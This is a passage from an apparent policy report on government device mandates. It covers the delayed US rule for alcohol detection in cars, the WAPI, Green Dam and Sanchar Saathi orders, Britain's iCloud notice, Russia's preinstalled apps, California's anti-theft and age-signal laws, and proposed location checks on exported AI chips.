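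The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told NHTSA that even a system with 99.99 per cent accuracy would be unacceptable because it would still disrupt millions of trips and could put people in danger. The table supports the claim about disrupted trips, but whether that disruption makes the system unacceptable depends on how much harm the system would prevent.

Crashes involving a driver at or above the limit killed 12,429 people in 2023 and, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026), 11,904 in 2024. Section 24220 cites an IIHS estimate that the technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year. On that estimate, technology that was 99.9 per cent accurate would wrongly lock drivers out about 24,000 times for each life saved.

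The value of the lives saved may outweigh the harm from 227 million wrongful lockouts a year, at least if most lockouts are brief. NHTSA puts the full cost of a road death at about $14.1 million, so saving 9,400 lives a year would be worth about $133 billion, or some $580 per wrongful lockout. A driver who has to wait a minute and try again loses far less than that. A nurse who misses a shift may lose about as much, and someone escaping a violent partner could lose much more. The calculation also leaves out the price of the equipment and assumes that drunk drivers do not learn to defeat it.

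One compromise would be to set the sensor to a blood alcohol level of 0.15, nearly twice the limit. It would then rarely stop anyone who was sober and could still prevent many deaths, since Congress found that 68 per cent of fatal drunk-driving crashes in 2019 involved a driver at or above that level. But section 24220 requires any system that measures blood alcohol to detect 0.08, so Congress would probably have to change the law.

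### The missed deadline

NHTSA asked for public comment in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 distinct responses, but it missed the November deadline for issuing a rule. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), its report to Congress the next month, explained the delay. In its 2026 report, the agency said the 2024 findings had not materially changed. It says it is still committed to issuing the rule but gives no date.

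NHTSA is usually late, so the delay is not good evidence that it has given in to the mandate's opponents. Between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered it to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 it had finished six, all after their deadlines, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). The agency has also shrunk from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

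Opponents in Congress have tried to stop the rule mainly by denying NHTSA the money to write it:

| Date | Where | For defunding | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Full House | 201 | 229 |
| 22 January 2026 | Full House | 164 | 268 |
| 3 June 2026 | House Appropriations Committee | 33 | 26 |

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, proposed the first two amendments. Only 19 Republicans voted against him in 2023 (The Federalist, *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve Kill Switch Mandate*, 2023), but 57 did in January 2026 (Ratchet+Wrench, *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House*). Some may have opposed the second amendment because they didn't want to disturb the large spending package it would have changed, not because they supported the mandate. The package passed 341 to 88 the same day (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026).

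The third attempt succeeded in committee. Michael Cloud (R-Texas) offered the amendment with Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Marie Gluesenkamp Perez (D-Washington). The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Transportation, Housing, and Urban Development Appropriations Act* (2026) describes it as blocking section 24220 while preserving money for research. MADD (2026) objected that it replaced a duty to regulate with permission to conduct a study. The amendment would take effect only if both houses passed a spending bill that contained it.

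Members of Congress have also proposed outright repeal. The No Kill Switches in Cars Act was introduced in February 2025, and the House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing Examining Legislative Options to Strengthen Motor Vehicle Safety* lists it among the bills for a hearing.

### The "kill switch" claim

The title of that bill reflects what many people believe about section 24220. The law does require a kill switch in the broad sense of a function that disables a device. But the car would trigger it using its own sensors, without a command from anyone outside, whereas the owner of a stolen phone can trigger its anti-theft kill switch remotely.

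Many opponents describe the mandate in ways that the text of section 24220 does not support. The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) says that it "empowers government to remotely disable the vehicles". In the Breitbart article *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision* (Moran, 2026), Representative Andy Harris called the policy "the federal government controlling your car in the name of safety".

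By July 2026 the claim had become a warning on social media that every 2027 model would have a kill switch the government could use at any time. Two publications for car buyers and enthusiasts corrected it that month, in *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (Consumer Reports, 2026) and *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026). The date alone made the claim impossible, because carmakers will have at least two years to comply after NHTSA issues a rule.

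MADD lists things the law does not authorise, including remote shutdown, GPS tracking and police access to a driver's data. The list is accurate, but not authorising something is weaker than prohibiting it. Many new cars have a mobile data connection, and some manufacturers can already immobilise a stolen car remotely. If a car has a function that stops it from starting, a later software update could perhaps let someone trigger that function remotely. This would need a new decision by a carmaker, a court or Congress, but section 24220 would have put part of the technology in place. AI chip makers raise a similar worry about disabling functions in their products.

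The more careful critics focus on data. A week after President Biden signed the law, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union warned that the freedom Congress had left the Transportation Department could lead to a "privacy disaster". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Driver Impairment and Privacy* asked regulators to limit what the systems collect and keep, and pointed out that Congress had set no accuracy threshold. A camera that watches the driver's face throughout a journey produces records that insurers, police and lawyers would find useful, whereas a breath sensor could discard each reading immediately.

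MADD agrees with much of this. Its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) rejects any technology that gives the government or police information or access, and after the June vote MADD offered to work with any member of Congress on privacy. A clause that banned remote shutdown and kept the data in the car would answer most of the privacy critics with little loss of safety, but it would not satisfy people who object to being tested by their own car. Cloud complained of a "surveillance system that treats every law abiding American driver as a suspect", and that would still be partly true if the sensor recorded nothing.

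Carmakers have mostly argued that the technology is immature. NHTSA reports that industry experts consider no system reliable enough to support a requirement, especially one that restricts driving. Carmakers have an obvious interest in avoiding the expense and angry customers, but NHTSA reached much the same conclusion in its own review.

### The comparison with automatic emergency braking

The same 2021 Act ordered NHTSA to require automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent crash. NHTSA's 2024 rule requires it in nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. The system must brake for a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 90 miles an hour, and it must detect pedestrians, including in the dark.

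On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking (AEB) deadline for large carmakers to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The agency explained in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 models still struggled to avoid collisions at high speed and in low light. Despite the title, the change is a proposal, with 60 days for public comment. Safety groups protested. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), called the delay unnecessary because the 2024 rule had given carmakers more than five years to comply and 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of the technology.

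Carmakers also fought the braking rule, and their trade association sued to overturn it in January 2025. But the dispute was over whether they could meet the standard, and no popular movement opposed the brakes. In May 2026 a House committee voted to extend braking protections to cyclists and motorcyclists, which Consumer Reports noted with approval. The provision was part of a much larger bill that passed 48 to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. The margin is therefore weak evidence of support for the braking provision itself, though it suggests that hardly anyone in either party thought it worth opposing.

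Emergency braking also overrides the driver and makes mistakes. A car that brakes hard for no reason on a motorway may be more dangerous than one that won't leave a driveway, and NHTSA has asked for data on how often such braking happens. People probably react differently to the two systems more because of what each implies about the driver. Emergency braking takes over briefly to prevent a crash that the driver would also want to avoid, while an alcohol sensor checks whether the driver is committing a crime and can prevent them from using the car.

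Familiarity must have helped as well. In 2016 twenty carmakers voluntarily promised NHTSA and IIHS that they would make basic emergency braking standard by 2022, so millions of people had driven cars with the feature before the government required it. Nobody has yet bought a car with a passive alcohol sensor, so the public knows the idea only from what supporters and opponents say about it.

IIHS plans to include features that address impaired driving in the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, and NHTSA is considering listing them in its new-car ratings. Either step would give carmakers a reason to sell the sensors before any rule required them. It would also provide data, which NHTSA now lacks, on how often the sensors are wrong in everyday use.

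## National mandates on phones and computers sold worldwide

Manufacturers design most phones and computers for the world market. When one government orders them to add a feature, they can put it in every unit, build a separate version for that place, stop selling there or try to get the order withdrawn. China, India, Britain, Russia and California have issued such orders since 2003. All were binding laws or official orders, except for one unwritten condition China attached to phone licences. Two of China's orders and one of India's failed before they took effect, while Russia and California, with much smaller markets, got most of what they asked for.

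### WAPI, China's wireless security standard

By 2001, researchers could recover the key to Wi-Fi's original encryption by intercepting enough traffic. While the industry worked on a lasting replacement, Chinese engineers developed their own, WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI). In May 2003, the Chinese government issued two standards that made WAPI compulsory in wireless networking equipment from 1 December, according to *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004), a timeline from an American technology trade association.

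In WAPI, a laptop and a wireless access point each hold a certificate, a file that proves identity. When the laptop tries to connect, the access point sends both certificates to a server, which checks them and returns the result. If both are genuine, the two devices agree on a key and begin encrypting. The design was reasonable and, unlike Wi-Fi's original encryption, protected people against fake access points.

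Foreign companies objected mainly to the conditions for using WAPI. The Chinese government had classified its cipher, as the NSA had classified Skipjack, and foreign manufacturers could use it only through an agreement with a Chinese company on an official list. The US government later complained, in the WTO's *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009), that this had effectively forced foreign makers to share technical secrets with their competitors. Internet News' *Intel Tells China* reported that companies could not judge whether WAPI was better or worse than the industry's own replacement because China had not released a specification.

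In November 2003 China moved the deadline to June 2004. Intel and Broadcom then announced they would stop selling the affected chips in China at the end of May. Accounts of the other chipmakers conflict. Consortium Standards Bulletin (2019) lists Texas Instruments among the companies that refused, but Internet News reported at the time that Texas Instruments and Atheros would fully support WAPI. Dell also said it had a plan to comply. The boycott was incomplete, but Intel's part in it was a serious threat because Intel sold its laptop processors and Wi-Fi chips as a package that Chinese laptop makers also bought. The mandate depended on chipmakers, which gave Intel leverage over the government.

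The US government intervened on the companies' behalf. In March 2004 Secretary of State Colin Powell, the Commerce Secretary and the US Trade Representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice premiers. They warned that China would be the only country to require a specific encryption standard for general consumer use, and that compulsory partnerships appeared to break its commitments to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The threat of a formal complaint was credible because the United States had opened a WTO case over China's semiconductor taxes that month. Vice President Dick Cheney raised WAPI with Chinese officials in April.

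At a regular trade meeting in Washington on 21 April 2004, China agreed to "suspend indefinitely" the requirement. USTR's *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004) records further promises to revise WAPI in light of comments from Chinese and foreign firms and to take part in international work on wireless encryption. No court or WTO panel ever ruled on the standard.

*WAPI*, a University of Manchester case study by Gao, attributes the failure to foreign companies' strong objections. Scott Kennedy, who studies Chinese industrial policy, gives more weight to opposition inside China. He told Salon (2006) that Chinese electronics manufacturers had also objected, because a confrontation with the West would have hurt their businesses, and that WAPI had political backing but very little industry support. The two accounts are broadly compatible, because Intel's threat would have mattered much less if Chinese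 manufacturers had been able to buy the same chips at home.

### WAPI's return in phones

After the suspension, China could still promote WAPI through equipment authorisation, because phones need government approval before they can be sold there. For years the authorities approved no phone that could connect to the internet over Wi-Fi, so foreign manufacturers had to disable the feature for the Chinese market.

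In 2009 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology created a process for approving phones with Wi-Fi. That September its officials told American diplomats that the ministry would approve these phones only if they also supported WAPI. According to the WTO submission, the officials acknowledged that no written rule contained this condition, and China had not notified the WTO of it. In October the United States submitted questions about the condition to a WTO committee, including why China had not published it. An unwritten condition is harder to challenge because the complaining government must first prove that it exists.

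Apple's iPhone went on sale in China on 30 October 2009 without Wi-Fi, although unofficial importers had already brought in an estimated 1.5 to 2 million iPhones that had it (McDonald, 2009, *iPhone comes to China without key feature*). The official price of the top model was 6,999 yuan (about $1,025), some 20 per cent more than street merchants charged for one with Wi-Fi. A research firm told McDonald that China had relaxed its ban on Wi-Fi in phones in May, after Apple had begun making the iPhones. Apple had reportedly prepared versions with and without Wi-Fi for the Chinese tests, according to Interfax's *Wi-Fi-disabled iPhone awaiting MIIT approval, faces trademark dispute*.

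Apple then accepted the condition. In April 2010 a Chinese regulator approved the radio frequencies of a new Apple phone that supported WAPI, according to MacRumors' *Apple Continues to Make Progress on Chinese Wi-Fi-Capable iPhone* (2010). Tech Wire Asia's *China Unicom to sell Apple’s iPhone with Wi-Fi* (2010) reported that an iPhone with Wi-Fi went on sale that August.

China was asking for much less by then. It had published the cipher in 2006, so manufacturers no longer needed a Chinese partner to obtain it. The phones also kept ordinary Wi-Fi, and an owner who never came across a WAPI network would not notice the addition. Apple's alternative was to keep selling a phone that was worse and more expensive than the smuggled one.

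### Green Dam

On 19 May 2009, the same ministry notified computer manufacturers that every new PC sold in China after 1 July had to come with a filtering program called Green Dam Youth Escort. The Finance Ministry and a Communist Party office co-issued the notice, and the government paid for the software so that the public could use it free, according to the OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam*.

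Green Dam's official purpose was to protect children from pornography. Three computer scientists at the University of Michigan, Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, downloaded the program and published *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* on 11 June 2009. They showed that it blocked politically sensitive material as well as adult content. eWeek's *Chinese Green Dam Software Blocks Falun Gong and Other Content* (2009) highlighted one of the targets, Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government had banned.

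The team also found that any website a Green Dam user visited could take control of the computer. To check a page's address against its lists, the program copied the address into a fixed-size block of memory without making sure it would fit. An attacker could write a page with an overlong address that overwrote neighbouring memory and made the computer run the attacker's instructions. A second flaw, in how the program updated its lists of banned sites, could have let the supplier or an impostor install other software. The researchers found all this in less than twelve hours of testing and advised users to remove Green Dam at once.

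The mandate would have put the same flaws, which are common in hastily written software, in tens of millions of new PCs a year. The supplier issued a corrected version within days, but the Michigan team soon reported that an attacker could still take control of it. Parts of the program's blocking lists also appeared to come from CyberSitter, an American filtering product whose owner threatened legal action against PC makers that shipped Green Dam.

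Chinese internet users mocked and criticized the program online, and the Chinese press printed some of the criticism. The US Commerce Secretary and Trade Representative wrote to their Chinese counterparts that the order might break WTO rules, and more than twenty business associations from several countries appealed to Premier Wen Jiabao. Most manufacturers avoided openly refusing, and a few, including Acer and Lenovo, began supplying the software.

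On 30 June, hours before the deadline, the ministry postponed the requirement, saying that some manufacturers needed more time. In August the minister, Li Yizhong, said that individual buyers could choose whether to install the software, but schools and internet cafés would still have to. *An Analysis of the Green Dam Youth Escort Software*, a later technical study, says the government shelved the plan in the face of intense international media attention. The timing fits, but domestic ridicule, the security flaws and the copyright claim all emerged in the same three weeks, and the ministry never explained which of them influenced its decision.

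China continued to pursue filtering, and in September 2009 it ordered internet providers to install a system called Blue Dam in their networks. Like the telephone carriers that CALEA covers, the providers were few, licensed and unable to leave. Customers could not uninstall the system because it was not on their computers.

### India's Sanchar Saathi order

India's telecommunications department runs Sanchar Saathi, an app for reporting fraudulent calls and blocking lost or stolen phones. On 28 November 2025 the department ordered manufacturers and importers to preinstall the app on every phone for the Indian market within 90 days. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Telecommunications withdrew directions mandating installation of Sanchar Saathi mobile application*, they also had to make the app visible and accessible, and to try to add it through software updates to devices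 they had already made. The directive was binding but confidential, according to Tech Observer's *Govt withdraws order mandating pre-installed Sanchar Saathi app on all phones*.

The order stayed secret for only a few days. Once the press had it, opposition politicians and privacy groups attacked it as a surveillance tool, and Apple and Google made clear they would not comply (Ellis-Petersen, 2025, *India revokes order to preload smartphones with state-owned security app*). On 3 December the communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, told parliament that the government was open to amending the directive. Hours later his ministry dropped it (Sharma, 2025, *Ministry scraps order to pre-install Sanchar app*).

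The ministry gave a different reason for the withdrawal. According to Outlook Business' *DoT Revokes Mandatory Sanchar Saathi Preload on Phones Amid Privacy Backlash*, it cited a one-day surge of about 600,000 downloads and said the app's "increasing acceptance" made compulsion unnecessary. This is hard to believe as the whole explanation, because the surge came while the order was in the news and 600,000 people are a tiny fraction of India's phone owners. The order lasted only five days, so nobody learned whether Apple and Google would have defied it in a market that both badly want.

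### Britain's order to Apple

British law lets the government serve a company with a technical capability notice, a binding order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The company must not reveal that it has received a notice. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received one about iCloud, its online storage service.

The notice concerned a setting called Advanced Data Protection. Normally Apple holds the keys to most of what people store in iCloud, including phone backups, and can decrypt the data when the authorities present a lawful request. When a user turns the setting on, the keys stay on the user's own devices, so Apple can hand over only data it cannot read. The normal arrangement resembles key escrow, with Apple as the escrow agent, although Apple offers it partly because customers forget their passwords.

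As far as outsiders know, Apple did not build a new way into the protected data. Later in February 2025, it stopped new British users from turning the setting on and said existing British users would eventually have to turn it off. Apple can only now attribute the block on new users to the government, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026). Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. People elsewhere could still use it in November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

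Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases. Privacy International and Liberty, two campaign groups, filed a separate complaint with two other claimants in March 2025, according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. The US government also objected. President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. In August 2025, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.

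Britain then narrowed its demand to users in the UK, and Apple went back to the tribunal to challenge the narrower demand too (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). American diplomacy seems to have protected only people outside Britain.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, after ministers had refused for almost two years to say whether it had. The judges found that confirming this would tell Britain's adversaries nothing they could not find elsewhere. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and its text is still secret. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The government told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep helping the police as it has for years. That is accurate for customers who never used Advanced Data Protection, but those who did must give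 up a protection they had chosen.

### Russia's preinstalled apps

In December 2019 President Putin signed a law that bans the sale of phones, computers and smart televisions unless they come with preinstalled Russian software from a government list. Russians called it the "law against Apple", because Apple did not let anyone else preinstall programs on the iPhone. Electronics retailers asked Putin to veto the bill, and Russian newspapers reported that Apple might leave the market. The government postponed the start twice, from July 2020 to January 2021 and then to April.

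The list for phones included a browser, a map program, a social network and an app for public services. Makers of Android phones could install these at the factory, as many already did with apps from commercial partners. Apple reached a compromise with the Russian government under which new iPhones showed an extra setup screen, only in Russia, that offered the Russian apps and let the owner decline any or all of them.

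From July 2021 a company that sold non-compliant devices risked a fine of up to 200,000 roubles, then less than $3,000. The fine was trivial for Apple, so the threat of losing sales must have mattered more. Apple ended its sales in Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, but the law stayed in force and the government kept adding to the list of required apps. Since September 2025 the list has included Max, a state-backed messaging app that critics regard as a surveillance tool. Manufacturers had accepted the law when the list was mostly ordinary consumer apps, and the government could add Max without a new agreement with them.

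### California's anti-theft law

In 2014 California passed a law requiring a kill switch in smartphones made from July 2015 onward and sold in the state. The owner can trigger the switch remotely, for example by logging in to a website after a theft, and can later reverse it. Once triggered, it makes the phone unusable to anyone without the owner's password. Manufacturers must offer the function during setup as the default choice, though the owner may turn it off. A seller who knowingly breaks the law owes $500 to $2,500 for each phone. Officials generally need a court order to use the switch to cut off someone's phone.

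The wireless industry's trade association fought the bill, warning that hackers could disable phones and that each state might write different rules. In April 2014 the state senate narrowly rejected the bill, and the industry promised to offer anti-theft tools voluntarily by July 2015. The senate passed the bill in May, after its author had removed tablets from it and delayed the deadline by six months. Apple and Microsoft then withdrew their opposition.

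Apple had little left to oppose in California's mandate because it had introduced its own anti-theft lock, Activation Lock, in September 2013. Google added a similar lock to Android in early 2015. Neither company confined the feature to California. A phone that thieves cannot resell appeals to buyers everywhere, and a separate Californian version would have cost more than a universal one.

Police figures from three cities, which New York's attorney general published in June 2014, suggest that the lock worked:

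| City | Apple devices | Samsung devices |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, robberies | down 38% | up 12% |
| London, thefts | down 24% | up 3% |
| New York, robberies | down 19% | thefts of all kinds up over 40% |

The San Francisco and London figures compare the six months before and after Activation Lock appeared, while the New York figures compare the first five months of 2013 and 2014. Most Samsung phones lacked such a lock at the time, so they make a rough control group. If robbery had been falling overall, thefts of both Apple and Samsung phones should have fallen.

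The comparison has weaknesses. Samsung was selling more phones each year, so there were more to steal, and some thieves may have switched brands. The total therefore fell by less than the Apple column suggests. The officials who published the figures were also campaigning for kill-switch laws. Most importantly, every figure predates July 2015, so the data are evidence for Apple's feature and not for the mandate. Apple introduced the feature voluntarily, although pressure from officials since early 2013 may have influenced its decision. The law itself probably brought in the slower manufacturers and made the lock a default.

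The locks' effect on theft also did not last everywhere. Phone thefts in London rose from about 29,000 in 2020, when the pandemic kept people indoors, to about 80,000 in 2024, although nearly all the phones had locks by then. Gangs ship many of the stolen phones abroad, where dealers break them up for parts or find ways to get them unlocked.

### Age signals from operating systems

California's newest device mandate, the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. It applies to the operating systems of computers, mobile devices and "any other general-purpose computing device", wording nearly as broad as that of the Hollings bill on copy protection.

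Suppose a father sets up a tablet for his 11-year-old daughter. The operating system must ask for her age or date of birth, which it converts into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. When she downloads and opens a game, the game's developer must request her bracket and will receive "under 13", without her name or birthday. The law then treats the developer as knowing her age range, so the company cannot claim ignorance of it under other laws that protect children.

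Nobody checks what the parent enters, so the signal is accurate only if the parent is honest, but a child cannot change it app by app. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) presents the system as a compromise between asking children to tick a box on every site, which they can easily get around, and making everyone send identity documents to dozens of companies.

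Large technology companies supported California's AB 1043, according to *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* (Hutnik, VanDruff and colleagues, 2025). The legislature had made the bill easier to accept by removing its provisions on parental controls (California Legislature, *AB 1043*, 2025). The companies may also have preferred it to the stricter laws that other states were passing, some of which require app stores to verify ages.

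The main resistance came afterwards, from developers of open-source operating systems such as Linux. Volunteers around the world maintain many of these systems, often with no company behind them, and anyone can delete an age prompt and redistribute the result. The FCC had faced the same problem with open-source television tuners and the broadcast flag, and never resolved it. Under California's AB 1856, which became law on 10 September 2026, those who distribute an operating system under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it do not count as providers. EFF's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) credits public outrage for the exemption.

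AB 1856 also nearly extended the mandate to browsers and websites. Newsom had asked legislators to address complaints from streaming services and game developers, whose customers often share one account across a family. The bill's author, Buffy Wicks, used the opportunity to add the expansion. The technology trade group TechNet objected that websites had no clear way to comply, and EFF argued that the expansion would further harm privacy and free speech. Legislators dropped it over the summer, and EFF withdrew its opposition to the amendments, though it still considers the 2025 law a threat to anonymity. The final bill passed 39 to 0 in the senate and 69 to 0 in the assembly, according to CyberInsider (2026).

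The mandate also covers devices set up before 2027. Before 1 July 2027, providers must offer a way to enter the user's age on those devices through a software update, according to the final text from CalMatters (2026). The penalty is up to $2,500 for each affected child if the violation is negligent and up to $7,500 if it is intentional. A company that negligently failed to provide the signal for 100,000 children could owe up to $250 million. Companies that make a good-faith effort are not liable for signals that turn out to be wrong.

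### What decided the outcomes

Market size only partly explains which mandates succeeded. China gave way twice and India once, although no manufacturer wants to lose either market, while California, with about 39 million people, did not give way. Size did matter when a government was patient, as Apple's acceptance of WAPI shows. A smaller country can also succeed for a while if its own companies dominate the market. *The political economy of standards setting by newcomers* contrasts WAPI with WIPI, a software platform for mobile internet services that South Korea adopted as a national standard in 2005. Samsung and LG supported WIPI in their Korean phones, but the requirement kept many foreign phones out. South Korea dropped it in April 2009, and the iPhone arrived that November.

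A company is more willing to comply with a national mandate when a separate local version is cheap to make, but such a version also keeps the mandate's effects within that country. Apple could satisfy Russia with a setup screen, whereas WAPI affected the design of chips, which manufacturers want to make identical everywhere. Britain's order, for example, removed a feature only from British accounts. Companies usually export a mandated feature only when it is cheaper to ship everywhere or when customers elsewhere want it, and both were true of the anti-theft lock.

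Companies resisted Green Dam and Sanchar Saathi because they worried about precedent. Cost cannot explain their resistance, since both programs only had to be copied onto devices. Rollins wrote that the industry's concern over WAPI "was bigger than China", because other governments might have imposed their own standards. During the Clipper debate, American companies feared that foreign customers would avoid products built to US government specifications, and China now raises a similar objection to proposed controls in American AI chips.

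Diplomacy was probably decisive for WAPI in 2004, when three US cabinet members and the Vice President intervened, and it also limited Britain's order. It worked more through the threat of trade complaints than through the trade rules themselves. No trade tribunal decided any of these cases, and the only Chinese requirement that survived was unwritten. Diplomacy also depends on the United States taking the companies' side, which it had no reason to do against California.

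Domestic opposition seems to have acted faster than foreign pressure. India's government backed down within days, before any foreign state had seriously pressured it, and Chinese manufacturers' objections weakened WAPI at home. In Russia, where critics had fewer ways to resist, the list of compulsory apps grew. Britain's secrecy made opposition harder to organise, although an order that visibly removes a feature from millions of phones is hard to hide.

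Most of the mandates that companies accepted required features that people wanted or could ignore. Buyers wanted California's anti-theft lock, many parents may want its age signal, and owners could decline Russia's apps on an iPhone and ignore WAPI. Similarly, the V-chip and banknote detection lasted because most people never had to deal with them. This does not fully separate the accepted mandates from the failures, because Chinese officials had said that users could uninstall Green Dam, and Scindia said much the same about Sanchar Saathi. Few people were reassured, probably because both programs came from the state and could watch what happened on the device. California's lock and age signal come from the companies that already write the phone's software, and neither sends anything to the government.

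## Location checks on exported AI chips

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI accelerators to China, but officials have little way of knowing where a chip goes after it leaves the country. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks on the location of advanced chips sold abroad. These checks might involve timing a chip's replies to trusted servers or sending an inspector to count machines in a data centre. As of 5 December 2026 the bill was not law, although congressional leaders planned to add it to the annual defence bill.

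Unlike the phone mandates of China, India and Russia, which applied to products sold at home, a location-check mandate would apply to chips that American companies sell to foreign buyers. Those buyers have no vote on the mandate, but they may be able to buy their chips elsewhere.

### The smuggling problem

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has few people for the job. Smugglers work through chains of companies in several countries, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls it almost impossible to stop them with the bureau's resources.

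Chips are certainly being smuggled into China, though nobody has a reliable count. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with its chips into China.

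Supporters of the bill want every exported chip to be easy to account for, so that BIS can concentrate on the ones that go missing. They also argue that the government might approve larger and faster shipments to friendly countries if it could tell that the chips had stayed there. The Heritage Foundation, which had objected to alcohol sensors in cars, published an article supporting the bill, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology also endorsed it, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, though they might win business from it.

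### How a timed reply limits a chip's location

A timing check requires a trusted server, often called a landmark, in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and returns the signature. The server then stops the clock and checks the signature with the matching public key.

The number must be unpredictable, or the chip could send its answer early and seem closer than it is. The signature keeps another machine near the server from answering in the chip's place.

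No signal travels faster than light. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the signal's speed, the distance *d* between the chip and the server must satisfy

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Light covers about 300,000 km a second, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km and the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer for enforcement because someone trying to cheat could send the signal part of the way by radio, which is faster than fibre.

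A chip can delay its reply, but it can't answer the server's request before receiving it. Indirect cables, busy networks and the time the chip takes to sign its reply all make it look farther away than it is. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, for instance, the maximum distance calculated from the reply time grows by 300 km. A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply could also come from a nearby chip.

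How useful a location check is depends on geography. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. But Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within about one millisecond to rule out China. That is hard to achieve unless the chip is close by and on a good connection. Using several servers helps because the chip has to be within the distance limit for each one.

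Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted by TechSpot, expected the method to show which country a chip is in. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, and ordinary network delays are often longer. Timing cannot give a street address, because a circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,200 square miles, enough for a large city and all its data centres.

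### What timing cannot show

Export rules also restrict who may use a chip, and a timing check can't show who is using it. A Chinese company that rents computing power in a Malaysian data centre is using chips that are in a permitted location. The Commerce Department addressed this separately in new rules on remote access, issued in November 2026.

The method also relies on tamper resistance, because anyone who copied the private key out of a chip could have another machine respond in its place. Stealing keys one chip at a time would probably be too expensive for an ordinary smuggler, but perhaps not for a state.

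Chips that fail to respond are probably the most common difficulty. Such a chip may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off for maintenance or in a secure data centre with no internet connection. If 1% of 100,000 legitimately held chips missed their check on a given day, BIS would have 1,000 cases to sort out. Asking the owners for an explanation would settle most of them, but that would take staff, and the bureau was already short of staff.

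### From tracking to a choice of methods

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, first proposed stronger controls. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. He said Nvidia's chips already contained much of the tracking technology, and independent experts agreed.

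The bill that followed concentrated on tracking. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate. Eight House members from both parties, including Foster and the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, introduced a House version on 15 May (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025).

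Huizenga drafted a longer version that August as an amendment to the previous year's defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) doubled the time from six months to a year and listed ways to comply. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a further version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes and criticises that version.

| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text |
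|---|---|---|---|
| What the check must do | Verify location | Permit location verification | Reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, as far as practicable |
| Deadline for Commerce to require it | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
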